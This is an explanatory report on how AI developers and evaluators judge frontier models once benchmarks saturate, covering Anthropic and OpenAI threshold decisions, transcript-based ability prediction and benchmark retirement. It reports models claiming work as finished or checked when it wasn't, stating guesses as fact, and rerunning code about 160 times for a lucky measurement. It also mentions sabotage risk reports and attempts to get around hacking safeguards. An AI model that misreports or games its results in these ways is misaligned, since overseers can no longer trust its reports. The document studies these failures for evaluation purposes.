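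Anthropic's policy had no formal threshold for hacking ability, but it had one for autonomy, which a model would cross if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. On the set of small research tasks, a score below 0.6 would have ruled this out. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, and Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604. Opus 4.6 had also passed the thresholds on most of its other automated research tests, so Anthropic stopped treating the tests as evidence that the model lacked this ability.

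The decision then rested mainly on a survey that asked 16 technical staff at Anthropic whether the model could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and software around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers. According to the company, each of them either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic about the model's abilities on reflection. It reported that none of the 16 believed the threshold was within reach.

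Anthropic followed up with the five because several of them had given other answers that seemed inconsistent. But it describes no similar conversations with the other eleven, so the follow-up could only lower the count. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in a risk report that Anthropic had also published in February. METR found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. It criticised the survey's sample size, framing and the granularity of its questions, and cited its own earlier research on how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such surveys. It also thought the argument did not account for how AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully.

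The case for ruling out dangerous help with biological weapons was weakening too. Opus 4.6 was the first Claude model to pass the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational biology set. The remaining evidence came mostly from people. In one trial, experts with doctorates wrote a long laboratory plan with the model's help, and their plans averaged 6.6 critical failures out of a possible 18. Anthropic had said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign, but it lowered the figure to 1.8 after consulting experts. The 6.6 average is above both figures, but the change means a future model could be considerably more helpful before it triggers the warning.

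Anthropic kept its existing safeguards for the model and published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work. Its policy required such a report only for models that had crossed the autonomy threshold, so the company was partly treating the model as if it had crossed that threshold. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy in March and thought the report generally represented its evidence clearly.

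### Claude Mythos Preview

By April, Anthropic could no longer learn anything new from Cybench. Claude Mythos Preview attempted 35 of the challenges ten times each and succeeded every time. The model had also nearly saturated Anthropic's own hacking challenges, so the company began testing whether it could find flaws in real software. Because of the results, Anthropic decided to offer the model only to selected partners for defensive work. No threshold in its safety policy required this restriction. The company based the decision on its own judgement of the model's abilities.

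Anthropic had changed the policy in February. The old version required it to decide whether each model needed a particular level of safeguards, so it looked for tests that could show whether a model had crossed a threshold. It still has to say whether a model has crossed one, but it now puts more weight on an overall assessment of risk, including how well the safeguards work. There is a good argument for this, since a model can be dangerous below a threshold set two years earlier, and strong safeguards can keep the risk low even after a model crosses one. But outsiders can check a score against a threshold much more easily than they can check an overall judgement.

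The threshold for automated research also became harder to reach. A model now crosses it if it could replace Anthropic's entire staff of research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI dramatically accelerates progress, for example by doubling its pace. Anthropic moved some of the concerns behind the old threshold into a separate category, the risk from misaligned AI systems with wide access, and acknowledges that several of its models already fall into it.

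Anthropic surveyed 18 staff about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic did not follow up with them, though it suspected that the numbers would have fallen if it had. Five of 16 staff had given similar answers about Opus 4.6 before a follow-up in February. Anthropic considers Mythos Preview significantly more capable than Opus 4.6, yet the answers were almost the same, so a survey like this probably can't detect even a large improvement.

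Anthropic gave more weight to everyday use. Its employees had worked with the model extensively, and the official responsible for the policy judged that it did not seem close to replacing them. In one example, the model reran identical code about 160 times to try to get a lucky measurement. The company admitted that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for such a judgement when the model does very well on any task defined clearly enough to be a formal test.

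Some evidence pointed the other way. Anthropic's index of overall capability showed progress speeding up, though the company said the supply of sufficiently hard benchmarks was "still a bottleneck" that made the model's score uncertain. It attributed the faster progress to advances by human researchers, which it could not describe publicly. Staff also reported that the model made them about four times as productive. Anthropic estimated that this would less than double the pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. The estimate is plausible, but readers of the system card can't check it.

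### Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos 5

For its next models, Anthropic could sometimes avoid the question by comparing them with an earlier one. In May, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.8 posed low risk partly because it was no more capable than Mythos Preview. This argument works for weaker models, but it depends on the judgement about the strongest one being right. Anthropic could not use it in June for Claude Mythos 5, which was more capable than Mythos Preview. It offered Mythos 5 to vetted partners and released the same underlying model to the public, with extra safeguards, as Claude Fable 5.

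The table gives scores from the companies' reports. ExploitBench measures how far a model gets in turning known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. The scores for Anthropic's models are the share of the benchmark's milestones that each model reached.

| Model | Cybench, single attempt | CyberGym | ExploitBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February) | 93% | 66% | |
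| Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 100% | 83.1% | 69% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (May) | not run | 78.1% | 40% |
| Claude Mythos 5 (June) | not run | 83.8% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | | | 100% |

Anthropic no longer runs Cybench. CyberGym can't separate Mythos 5 from Mythos Preview either, because their scores on its 1,507 tasks differ by only 0.7 points, about half a standard error. Nobody has established whether the unsolved tasks are solvable, so CyberGym may be saturated, or scores may merely have stalled. A test using known flaws in the Firefox browser did separate the models, with Mythos 5 producing a full working attack in 88.4% of 250 attempts and Mythos Preview in 70.8%.

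Mythos 5 also passed the highest human thresholds on all but one of Anthropic's automated research tests. The exception was writing a compiler, where it scored 85.3% against a threshold of 90%. Anthropic now bases its conclusion on the pace of overall progress and on examples of the model's mistakes from 886 everyday uses, rather than on these tests. In 41 of those uses the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and in 16 it reported work as finished or checked when it wasn't.

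These are real weaknesses, but Anthropic gives no comparable count of errors by human researchers. It also used Claude to find the mistakes, and Claude may have missed some. METR tested Mythos 5 before release on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate multi-week frontier research projects, but said it would need more time, tests and information to be more confident.

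In biology, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was near the threshold for help with novel weapons but had not crossed it. The strongest evidence that it had crossed came from an exercise on protecting crops from disease. Six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, each worked with an AI expert and Mythos 5. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams, which Anthropic took as a sign that the model cancelled out the specialists' advantage. But if all six teams had been equally good, generalists would have taken the top two places by chance one time in five, so the exercise is weak evidence about how much of the advantage remained.

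Anthropic had also changed the definition of this threshold. In April it had written that a very literal reading would already include Mythos Preview and many other models, since they make experts more productive. By June the threshold covered only models that could substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists. The new wording is probably closer to the danger that worries the company, but it is awkward for a developer to narrow a threshold just as its models approach it.

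Anthropic added safeguards without first settling these questions. It placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two tiers of hacking risk and below the novel-weapons threshold, but Fable 5 blocks many requests about hacking and advanced biology or passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. In the ExploitBench test, the hacking safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. If such safeguards work, the exact limit of the model's abilities matters less, but the safety case then depends on how well the safeguards resist attack. Anthropic doesn't expect them to be unbreakable, but it does expect them to withstand several days of continuous effort by top experts.

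### OpenAI and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI also acted before it was sure that Astra was dangerous. When it announced on 7 August that it could not rule out its "Critical" level of hacking ability in the model, it restricted Astra's access to networks and tools, strengthened protection of its weights and paused internal work with it that did not meet the new requirements. Under a strict rule-out approach, losing the evidence that the model was not dangerous was enough reason to act.

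Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but the software flaws it uses were public and OpenAI was worried about contamination. OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently, and Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol. During that test, Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then tested Astra on a well-protected browser and operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks.

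Success in this kind of test is far better evidence of danger than a high score on ExploitBench, because the test comes close to measuring the dangerous ability itself. A failure would have meant little if the experts had chosen an unusually hard target. Deciding whether the model had reached OpenAI's Critical level still required judgement, because one way to reach it is to develop such attacks on "many" protected systems, and OpenAI's announcement describes only a few. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its advanced hacking abilities. It reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get around the hacking safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

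### The UK AI Security Institute's harder tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests hacking ability on simulated networks that it keeps private. A model has to complete a long chain of steps to reach a set goal, and the institute records how far it gets. Its results for Mythos 5, which Anthropic published in the June system card, show that the tests can still measure improvement. Both Mythos models completed one simulated company network in six of ten attempts, but no model had completed a similar network with basic defences, where the best attempts reached step 21 of 23.

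Results on a simulated industrial control system show why the institute is cautious about what it infers from failures. Mythos Preview completed the test in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5 never did, though it is at least as good on most other hacking tests. The institute drew no strong conclusion from this about how well Mythos 5 could attack such systems. In April, Anthropic had reported that an early version of Mythos Preview failed on a simulated industrial network, probably the same one, in outside testing. Anyone who took that failure to rule out the ability would have been wrong within about two months.

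The institute also notes that its test networks are small and have no defenders who respond to an attack, so completing one does not show that a model could break into a well-run company. Its testers expect that models would do better if they could process more text.

### Whether judgement has replaced measurement

Critics argue that developers now decide for themselves whether their models are safe, on evidence nobody else can examine. The AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, praised Anthropic for publishing so much detail but argued that "transparency is not a substitute for oversight". He wanted harder hacking tests and independent evaluators with real authority. He also objected that Anthropic had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that was testing it. The company had disclosed this and called it a potential risk, though not a significant one for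 this model.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including the research tests, internal monitoring and the staff survey. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic. Outside review therefore gives some protection, though reviewers can't always make the evidence public.

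Anthropic accepts much of this criticism. It wrote in April that it relied increasingly on subjective judgements and was less confident in its conclusion about automated research than it had been for any earlier model. It argues that formal tests favour the models because AI does best on tasks with clear instructions and quick feedback. Employees who use a model every day see it misunderstand priorities and claim success too early, and a saturated test can't show either. This justifies using judgement, but not leaving it to people whose employer wants to release the model.

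In June Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its work, but that the speedup was well short of a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, which is roughly its threshold for automated research. It based this partly on internal measures and, for competitive reasons, published only some of them, so readers had to take much of the conclusion on trust. METR, an outside group, has since published an *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

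## What a saturated benchmark can still reveal

When Anthropic and OpenAI could no longer learn much from test scores, they turned to harder tests and their own judgement. But evaluators can still learn things from a saturated benchmark that the score doesn't show. Two models may both answer a question correctly, one directly and the other after several false starts, and their transcripts show the difference. Either model might also get the question wrong on another try.

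### Predicting ability from correct answers

*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other institutions, examines whether transcripts of a model's correct answers are enough to predict how it will do on harder questions. Nobody can check such a prediction until harder questions exist, so the researchers simulated saturation using past models and benchmarks.

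1. They grouped models into half-years by release date, usually eight to a group. To predict the ability of one group, they used only the previous group as reference models.
2. They treated an item as saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it.
3. They measured every model's true ability on the remaining, harder items with item response theory (IRT).
4. They gave each prediction method a sample of up to 100 saturated items, and only the transcripts in which a model had answered correctly. No method could therefore use the scores.

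The main test covered 16 models in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. The models date from late 2025 and early 2026, and all of them show their reasoning. As a baseline, the researchers ignored the transcripts and assigned every new model the average ability of the reference models.

They compared four methods with this baseline. One used simple features of the text, such as its length, the number of tool calls and the rate of hedging words. Another used embeddings, which represent a text as a list of numbers. A third had a language model rate each transcript from 1 to 10.

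The fourth method, pairwise judging, shows a language model two correct transcripts for the same item and asks which came from the more capable model. The judge sees each pair in both orders, in case it tends to favour whichever comes first. If it prefers the new model w times out of n, the method calculates

ℓ = log((w + 1) / (n − w + 1))

Comparisons between reference models, whose abilities are known, show how large ℓ usually is for a given difference in ability. Suppose the judge prefers the new model in 79 of 100 comparisons with one reference model, which makes ℓ about 1.29. If ℓ has been 1.5 for each unit of difference in ability between reference models, the new model is about 1.29 / 1.5 = 0.86 units better than that reference model. The method averages these estimates over all the reference models and benchmarks, giving more weight to benchmarks on which the judge has been accurate.

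The table gives the mean squared error of each method, so lower is better.

| Method | Coding | Cybersecurity | Mathematics | Science | All four areas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 0.65 | 1.37 |
| Text features | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.86 |
| Embeddings | 1.69 | 1.29 | 0.66 | 0.40 | 1.01 |
| Ratings of single transcripts | 1.41 | 1.48 | 0.85 | 0.31 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

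Pairwise judging had about a fifth of the baseline's error. The other three methods did somewhat better than the baseline on average, but not reliably once the researchers accounted for how unstable the methods' predictions were. When the researchers tested each area separately, even pairwise judging's improvement was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity.

The baseline is easy to beat because it assumes that new models are no better on average than those of the previous half-year. By the study's overall estimates, the chosen models' average coding ability was about −0.9 in early 2025, 0.3 in late 2025 and 1.3 in early 2026. Assuming that the gain from early to late 2025 would repeat gives a prediction of about 1.5 for early 2026, which is close. A trend line may therefore have achieved much of the fivefold improvement too.

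A trend line can't show which of the new models is strongest, and pairwise judging shows this only roughly. For the eight early 2026 models, its root-mean-square error was about 0.3 units in coding and 0.5 in science. Their overall abilities spanned about 1.05 units in coding and 0.54 in science. So pairwise judging could usually distinguish the best model from the worst in coding, but in science its error was about as large as the whole range.

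The method also benefited from how saturation was defined, because an item counted as saturated when three strong models solved it, even if weaker ones failed. When the researchers kept only the items that all the reference and target models had solved, the error of pairwise judging rose from 0.19 to 0.49 times the baseline's. It was still 0.19 in coding, but in science it was 1.18, worse than ignoring the transcripts. A fully saturated set of short science questions may therefore contain little usable information.

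### Where in the transcript the information is

To find out what the judge relied on, the researchers removed one kind of content at a time from the transcripts and repeated the predictions. They used 40 items per task in this test, so the errors for full transcripts differ slightly from those above.

| Area | Full transcript | Reasoning removed | Tool use removed | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
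| Coding | 0.18 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 2.14 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.39 |
| Science | 0.27 | 0.94 | no tools | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | 0.31 | 0.51 | no tools | 1.32 |

Removing the reasoning made predictions clearly worse in every area except mathematics, where the change could be due to chance. Removing tool use affected predictions in cybersecurity but not in coding, although it makes up about half of the transcripts in both. Removing the model's ordinary messages made no significant difference in any area.

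In coding, the information was also spread throughout the transcripts, and any single third was enough to beat the baseline. In cybersecurity, only the last third was enough, perhaps because the final steps of a successful attack differ most between strong and weak models.

One published example raises doubts about what the judge rewards. Two models correctly answered a question about the energy levels of a simple quantum system. The stronger model, GLM-5.2, wrote out a derivation, while gpt-oss-20b mostly recalled the result. The judge preferred GLM-5.2's answer regardless of which answer came first and praised its rigour, but missed an arithmetic slip in the derivation. When the judge rated the transcripts one at a time, it gave both a 6.

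The judge correctly identified the stronger model, but partly because that model's answer looked more thorough. A developer could train a weaker model to write like that. Length and wording can't be the whole explanation, since the text features predicted ability much less well than the judge did.

### The first reasoning models

The researchers also ran the method on earlier periods. In mathematics and science, it failed to improve on the baseline in four of ten cases. The worst case was mathematics in early 2025, when reasoning models first appeared among the targets. The judge and the reference models were all from late 2024 and did not reason at length.

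The method's mean squared error was 0.24 for the three new models that were not reasoning models and 6.20 for the five that were. It underestimated the reasoning models' ability by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On the IRT curve, if a model has a 50% chance of solving an item with a discrimination of 1, an underestimate of 2.5 units would put that chance at about 8%. Over all eight models, the method had a higher mean squared error than the baseline (3.97 against 3.41).

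The researchers suspected that the long reasoning text had confused the judge, so they hid that text from it. The error for the reasoning models fell to 3.37, which is still very large, and the drop could be chance. The relationship between how a model writes and how able it is had probably changed, and a calibration based on older models could not reflect this.

This is a serious limitation for catching unannounced passes, because a method that works while models improve in familiar ways but underestimates a new kind of model will miss the jumps that evaluators most need to notice. The sudden jump on FrontierMath, for example, came from o3, one of the first reasoning models. For the same reason, a low estimate from transcripts would be poor evidence that a model lacks a dangerous ability. A trend line would also have missed the early 2025 jump in mathematics.

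The method became accurate again once it was calibrated on reasoning models. In late 2025 its error in mathematics was 0.27, against 2.23 for the baseline. It also worked for new models more able than any reference model, as long as they came from the next half-year. Older reference models were much less useful. For early 2026 models in science, the error was 10.39 with references from 2023 and 0.25 with references from late 2025.

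Evaluators might be able to detect when the calibration no longer applies. In early 2025 the text-feature method's predictions in mathematics were far off the scale, with a mean squared error of 578, probably because the new transcripts were unlike any in the reference set. Predictions like these would give an evaluator good reason to write harder questions immediately, though the researchers didn't test this use.

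### Commercial models with hidden reasoning

Outsiders cannot see the full reasoning of most leading commercial models, and the reasoning is the part that helped most. The researchers therefore tested six of these models (Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash) with the reasoning hidden for every model, including the references. Pairwise judging beat the baseline on all six, and no other method did significantly better than the baseline.

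This test covered only coding, where the method works best and transcripts include many visible tool calls. The table above suggests that the method would also be useful in cybersecurity, where the error without reasoning is about half the baseline's. In science the error without reasoning is higher than the baseline's, so an outsider probably couldn't use the method on a commercial model's answers to biology questions. The developer could, because it has the full transcripts.

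Cost is a smaller obstacle. Pairwise judging cost $55 to $105 for each half-year of models, and in coding and cybersecurity about $6 was enough to beat the baseline. Writing and checking a new benchmark costs far more. Spending more on judging didn't always help, because the judge sometimes made the same mistakes on the additional items.

### Repeated tries and close variants

Evaluators can also learn more from easy questions by asking them repeatedly. Li and colleagues did this with their office tasks, and Claude Opus 5 solved many fewer of them on all twenty attempts than on a single attempt. *GardenBench* (2026) cites a similar result, in which an agent's success rate fell from 60% on one run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row.

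Counting only the items a model solves every time makes small differences look large. Suppose model A solves each of 400 items 99% of the time and model B 97% of the time. On a single run they score about 2 points apart, or about 2 standard errors. If an item counts only when a model solves it on all eight runs, they score about 92% and 78%, a gap of 5.7 standard errors. Averaging the same eight runs would also give a gap of 5.7 standard errors, so the added sensitivity comes from the extra runs. Requiring success on every run mainly shows how often a model would fail a user who needs consistency.

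*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to questions that people find easy. The Google benchmark has 544 items in 136 families of four. Each family has one original question, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four items correctly on all four tries, for a total of 16 correct answers.

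The best five of the 18 models tested scored 96% to 98% on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be consistent, with a range from 80.5% to 92.4%. The stricter score also separates these models better, with a gap between the best and fifth-best of about 2.9 standard errors across the 136 families, compared with about 1.7 on a single try.

Faisal (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first, scoring 97.8% on a single try and passing 92.4% of families. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 73.7% of families, although it beat GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were spread evenly, it would have passed only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its errors are therefore concentrated in about ten families, and it is very reliable on the rest.

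The benchmark overstates how often these models fail at everyday questions, because it includes a starting question only if at least one of five models from the first half of 2026 got it wrong at least once in four tries. The human comparison is also looser than the benchmark's name suggests. Faisal reports that human raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt, even though the organisers kept only questions that at least three of four raters got right. A person who made independent mistakes at that rate would get 16 answers in a row right about one time in five. People's mistakes probably cluster too, but the best models already do better than the average rater on a single attempt.

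Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) reports that models misjudged a position, direction or path in 31% of wrong answers and miscounted objects in 23%. Images appear in 58% of the items, which explains part of the 73% but probably not all of it. Longer reasoning helped much less with images than with text. The models had no code or web search, and some might have done better with a tool for enlarging parts of a picture.

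Rewording can also expose inconsistent answers to text questions. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) tested models on several carefully checked paraphrases of the same question. Overall accuracy could stay stable while individual answers flipped between right and wrong, so two versions of a model with the same score might fail on different questions.

Longer tasks show much larger gaps. ShellBench tests agents on personal errands involving emails, calendars and receipts, and runs each task three times under identical conditions. According to UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts*, the best agent, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded on all three runs in fewer than half of the tasks. About 10% of attempts that generally produced the right result still broke at least one safety requirement, and a score based only on the final result would have counted them as successes.

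Consistency scores can also saturate. Google reports in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* that leading models have made significant progress on the benchmark over the past six months. There are 136 families and the best score is 92.4%, so the top model would reach the ceiling by fixing its remaining ten or so failures.

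## How to re-run, retire and replace benchmarks

Asking easy questions repeatedly keeps a saturated benchmark useful for a while longer, but evaluators eventually need harder tests. They also need to know which tests no model has passed, and when anyone last checked.

### A routine for tracking tests

Published advice covers parts of such a routine. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators decide at the design stage what will trigger a revision or retirement, and that leaderboards show confidence intervals and the spread among the top systems. Ulurmak and Kurban's panels of fixed model copies would help evaluators work out when a change happened. The four states, thresholds and schedule below are a synthesis that goes beyond this advice.

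For each test, the evaluator records the exact model version and date of the last run, the harness, the effort setting, the score with its interval, the human baseline, the range of scores among the top five models, and the event that will trigger the next run. Each test is in one of four states.

| State | Condition | What the evaluator does |
|---|---|---|
| Unsolved | No model has clearly reached the threshold | Runs it on every update, including unannounced snapshots, and at least every 90 days |
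| Moving | A model has passed, and scores still separate the leading models | Runs it on new versions and uses it for ranking |
| Saturated | The top models are near the real ceiling and cannot be told apart | Stops ranking with it and keeps it as a cheap check |
| Retired | Leaks or faults have made the scores uninterpretable, or the check is no longer worth its cost | Stops running it and publishes the date and the reason |

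A test goes from unsolved to moving when a model's entire interval lies above the threshold and experts have read a sample of the model's successes. It becomes saturated when an item-by-item comparison can't distinguish the top-ranked model from the fifth, and experts find that most of the items all five fail are faulty. If those items are sound, the benchmark has only stagnated and keeps its state. A saturated test goes back to moving if a new model scores clearly higher than the others, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

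The 90-day run is included because people find better prompts for models that haven't changed. The average delay in detecting an ability is T(1/q − 1/2), where T is the time between runs and q is the chance that a run detects the ability. Frequent runs help less if each one reuses a harness that hides the ability, because q stays low.

### One invented benchmark over a year

Suppose LedgerCheck has 300 private questions, each asking for the error in a small company's accounts. Accountants average 52%. The best of five teams scores 70%, and that score becomes the threshold. All runs use the same harness at maximum effort.

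| Date | Model | Score (95% interval) | Range of top five | State | Next run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 January | Model A | 31% (26–36) | 31% to 12% | Unsolved | Next update, or 12 April |
| 10 March | Model A, new snapshot | 34% (29–39) | 34% to 12% | Unsolved | Next update, or 8 June |
| 20 May | Model A, next snapshot | 73% (71–75) | 73% to 30% | Moving | Next new version |
| 15 September | Five leading models | 93% for the best | 93% to 91% | Saturated | Every update, as a check |
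| 4 December | None | None | None | Retired | None |

The developer's note on the May snapshot has no scores, so this is an unannounced pass. The first run gives 72%, with an interval of 67% to 77% that includes the threshold. Four more runs bring the average to 73% over 1,500 answers and narrow the interval to 71% to 75%. This interval covers variation in the model's answers to these 300 questions, not the choice of questions. Rerunning the March snapshot on the same day gives 35%, so the higher score comes from the new snapshot. If the developer had already withdrawn the March copy, the evaluator could say only that the pass came sometime in those 71 days.

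In September all five models fail the same 16 items. Accountants find that 14 of these have wrong answer keys, so a model that answered every item correctly would score only about 95%. The best model fails 4 items that the fifth-best passes, and the fifth-best fails 10 that the best passes. Two equally capable models would produce a split at least this uneven about 18% of the time by chance. The benchmark is saturated. In December a newly released model recites several questions with their answers, and the evaluator retires the test.

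Testing every update need not cost much. ITHome's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cost an average of $0.98 per task at low effort and $10.04 at maximum. At those prices, 300 tasks cost about $300 at low effort and $3,000 at maximum. Low effort is a poor way to save money, because the model's index score was 23 points lower at that setting. Running 30 random questions at maximum effort also costs about $300, and a jump from 34% to 72% would still exceed three standard errors. A sample that small would miss a rise from 68% to 72%, so a promising result needs a full run.

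### Retiring a test without losing the record

Saturated tests are still useful for ranking small models and for detecting when an update has made a model worse. If each version is run once on all 300 LedgerCheck questions, a fall from 93% to 88% would be just large enough to detect. With 50 questions, the score would have to fall by about 14 points.

Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests models from many developers and combines the results in an index, shows how to retire a test openly. On 4 September it removed GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of the GPQA science questions, and published the date, the reason (saturation) and the tests it was adding. OpenAI also explained why it stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified. Without a dated notice, outsiders have to guess why a score is missing, as they do with the leading models' MMLU results.

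### Harder questions, and questions nobody has answered

Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* puts the usual life of a benchmark at one to three years before it saturates. In its May essay on reasoning benchmarks, Epoch AI described the old approach as text-only tasks that have easily graded answers, that human experts can finish in several hours, and that experts do better than models. It proposed dropping at least one of these features.

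The easiest change is to add images. At a gathering, Epoch AI staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture, then asked models to name the step in the manual that first used each part. The best models scored about 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. Epoch AI thinks one person can still make a useful visual benchmark in a week, though a test that easy to make may not stay useful for long.

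Adding a harder tier to a benchmark keeps its format and only delays saturation. GPT-6 Astra has already solved nearly all of FrontierMath's Tier 4. Epoch AI's FrontierMath: Open Problems can test for ability beyond that of human mathematicians because it collects problems they have tried and failed to solve. A program can check each proposed solution. These problems are hard to find but cheap to run. The percentage solved isn't a useful score, and a problem is less useful for measuring later models once one has solved it, so Epoch AI treats each problem as a case study.

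Scores on optimisation tasks can also rise above the human record. Epoch AI gives the example of AlgoTune, which measures how much a model speeds up numerical programs. Successive gains on it may get smaller for reasons unrelated to the model.

### Fresh items and private items

Refreshed tests get new questions at regular intervals. MathArena runs models on new competition problems and dates some of its other question sets by month. In Doroshenko's digest of benchmark results, Kimi K2.6 scored 72% on the January 2026 set of mathematics questions from research papers and 16% on a March set of a different kind. It ranked third of 26 models on the January set and second of 8 on the March set, so the raw scores are little help in judging whether it improved. Keeping some old questions in each new set would make scores easier to compare, but those questions could leak.

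New questions raise a benchmark's ceiling only if they are harder than the old ones. Like private questions, they mainly guard against memorisation. The saturation study included only four private benchmarks, too few to show whether keeping questions private delays saturation.

Artificial Analysis has moved furthest towards private questions. It doubled their share of its Intelligence Index to 40% in September, and version 5, released on 28 October, raised the share to 60%, counting tests with hidden answers. In the previous version, the best open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, was 3 points behind the leader. In version 5 the gap was 12 points, between Claude Opus 5.5 on 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on 46, although Kimi's developer had not yet released its weights. The best models with weights already available, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, scored 32. The company has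 since reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on version 5.

ITHome concluded that the private questions had removed scores that developers gained by training on public ones. That may be partly right, but version 5 also gave much more weight to long agent tasks, and open models could be worse at those. To separate the two explanations, evaluators would have to compare the same models on public and private questions of the same type. Kimi K3.1 Pro did lead one test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with 67%. However, Schaeffer and Räuker found Kimi K3.1 repeating rules from Terminal-Bench's hidden tests, so the lead is worth checking on altered tasks.

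### Contests and ratings

Epoch AI suggests entering models into the systems people already use to judge one another's work in fields without answer keys. The official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants' solutions, with little controversy. Epoch AI also asks whether a model could win a best-paper award at a machine-learning conference or publish an article in a law review. Such results would be convincing, but they come slowly and in small numbers, and they take time from judges who may not want the extra work.

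Ratings from head-to-head comparisons have no fixed maximum. Artificial Analysis rates models on AA-Briefcase, 91 tasks from simulated business projects that last several weeks. Language models compare two submissions and pick the one with the better analysis or presentation. The company combines these choices with a pass rate into an Elo rating, with GPT-5.5 at medium effort fixed at 1000. To include the rating in its index, it subtracts 500, divides by 2,000 and caps the result at 1, so all ratings above 2,500 get the same index score. The company says it may move this ceiling. It samples judges from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which reduces any preference for a judge's own family of models but may not remove it.

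Games can also test whether a model learns from experience. In July, Epoch AI released EBR-bench, which is based on a complex board game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to improve by playing it.

### METR's task lengths

METR reports a length of time instead of a percentage. It pays experts to do tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR then runs a model six times on every task and fits a curve of success against task length. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard the tasks are rather than how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

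The length of the longest tasks limits how long a time horizon METR can measure. In its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), METR described even its enlarged set of tasks as nearly saturated. In March, according to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), none of the roughly 230 tasks was over 30 hours long. When METR added results for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

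The 16-hour upper limit applied to METR's old tasks and should no longer be read as current. METR published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer. METR can't easily pay many experts to spend weeks on one task, so the lengths of the longest tasks probably depend more on estimates than on timed attempts.

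After the May result, the AI critic Gary Marcus argued in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the old tasks had plenty of room left, because Mythos had nearly exhausted them only at the 50% success level and users need far more reliability. Its 80% horizon was indeed much shorter. But METR found that reasonable alternative curves could double the 80% horizons of recent models while lowering their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Measuring a 99% horizon would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

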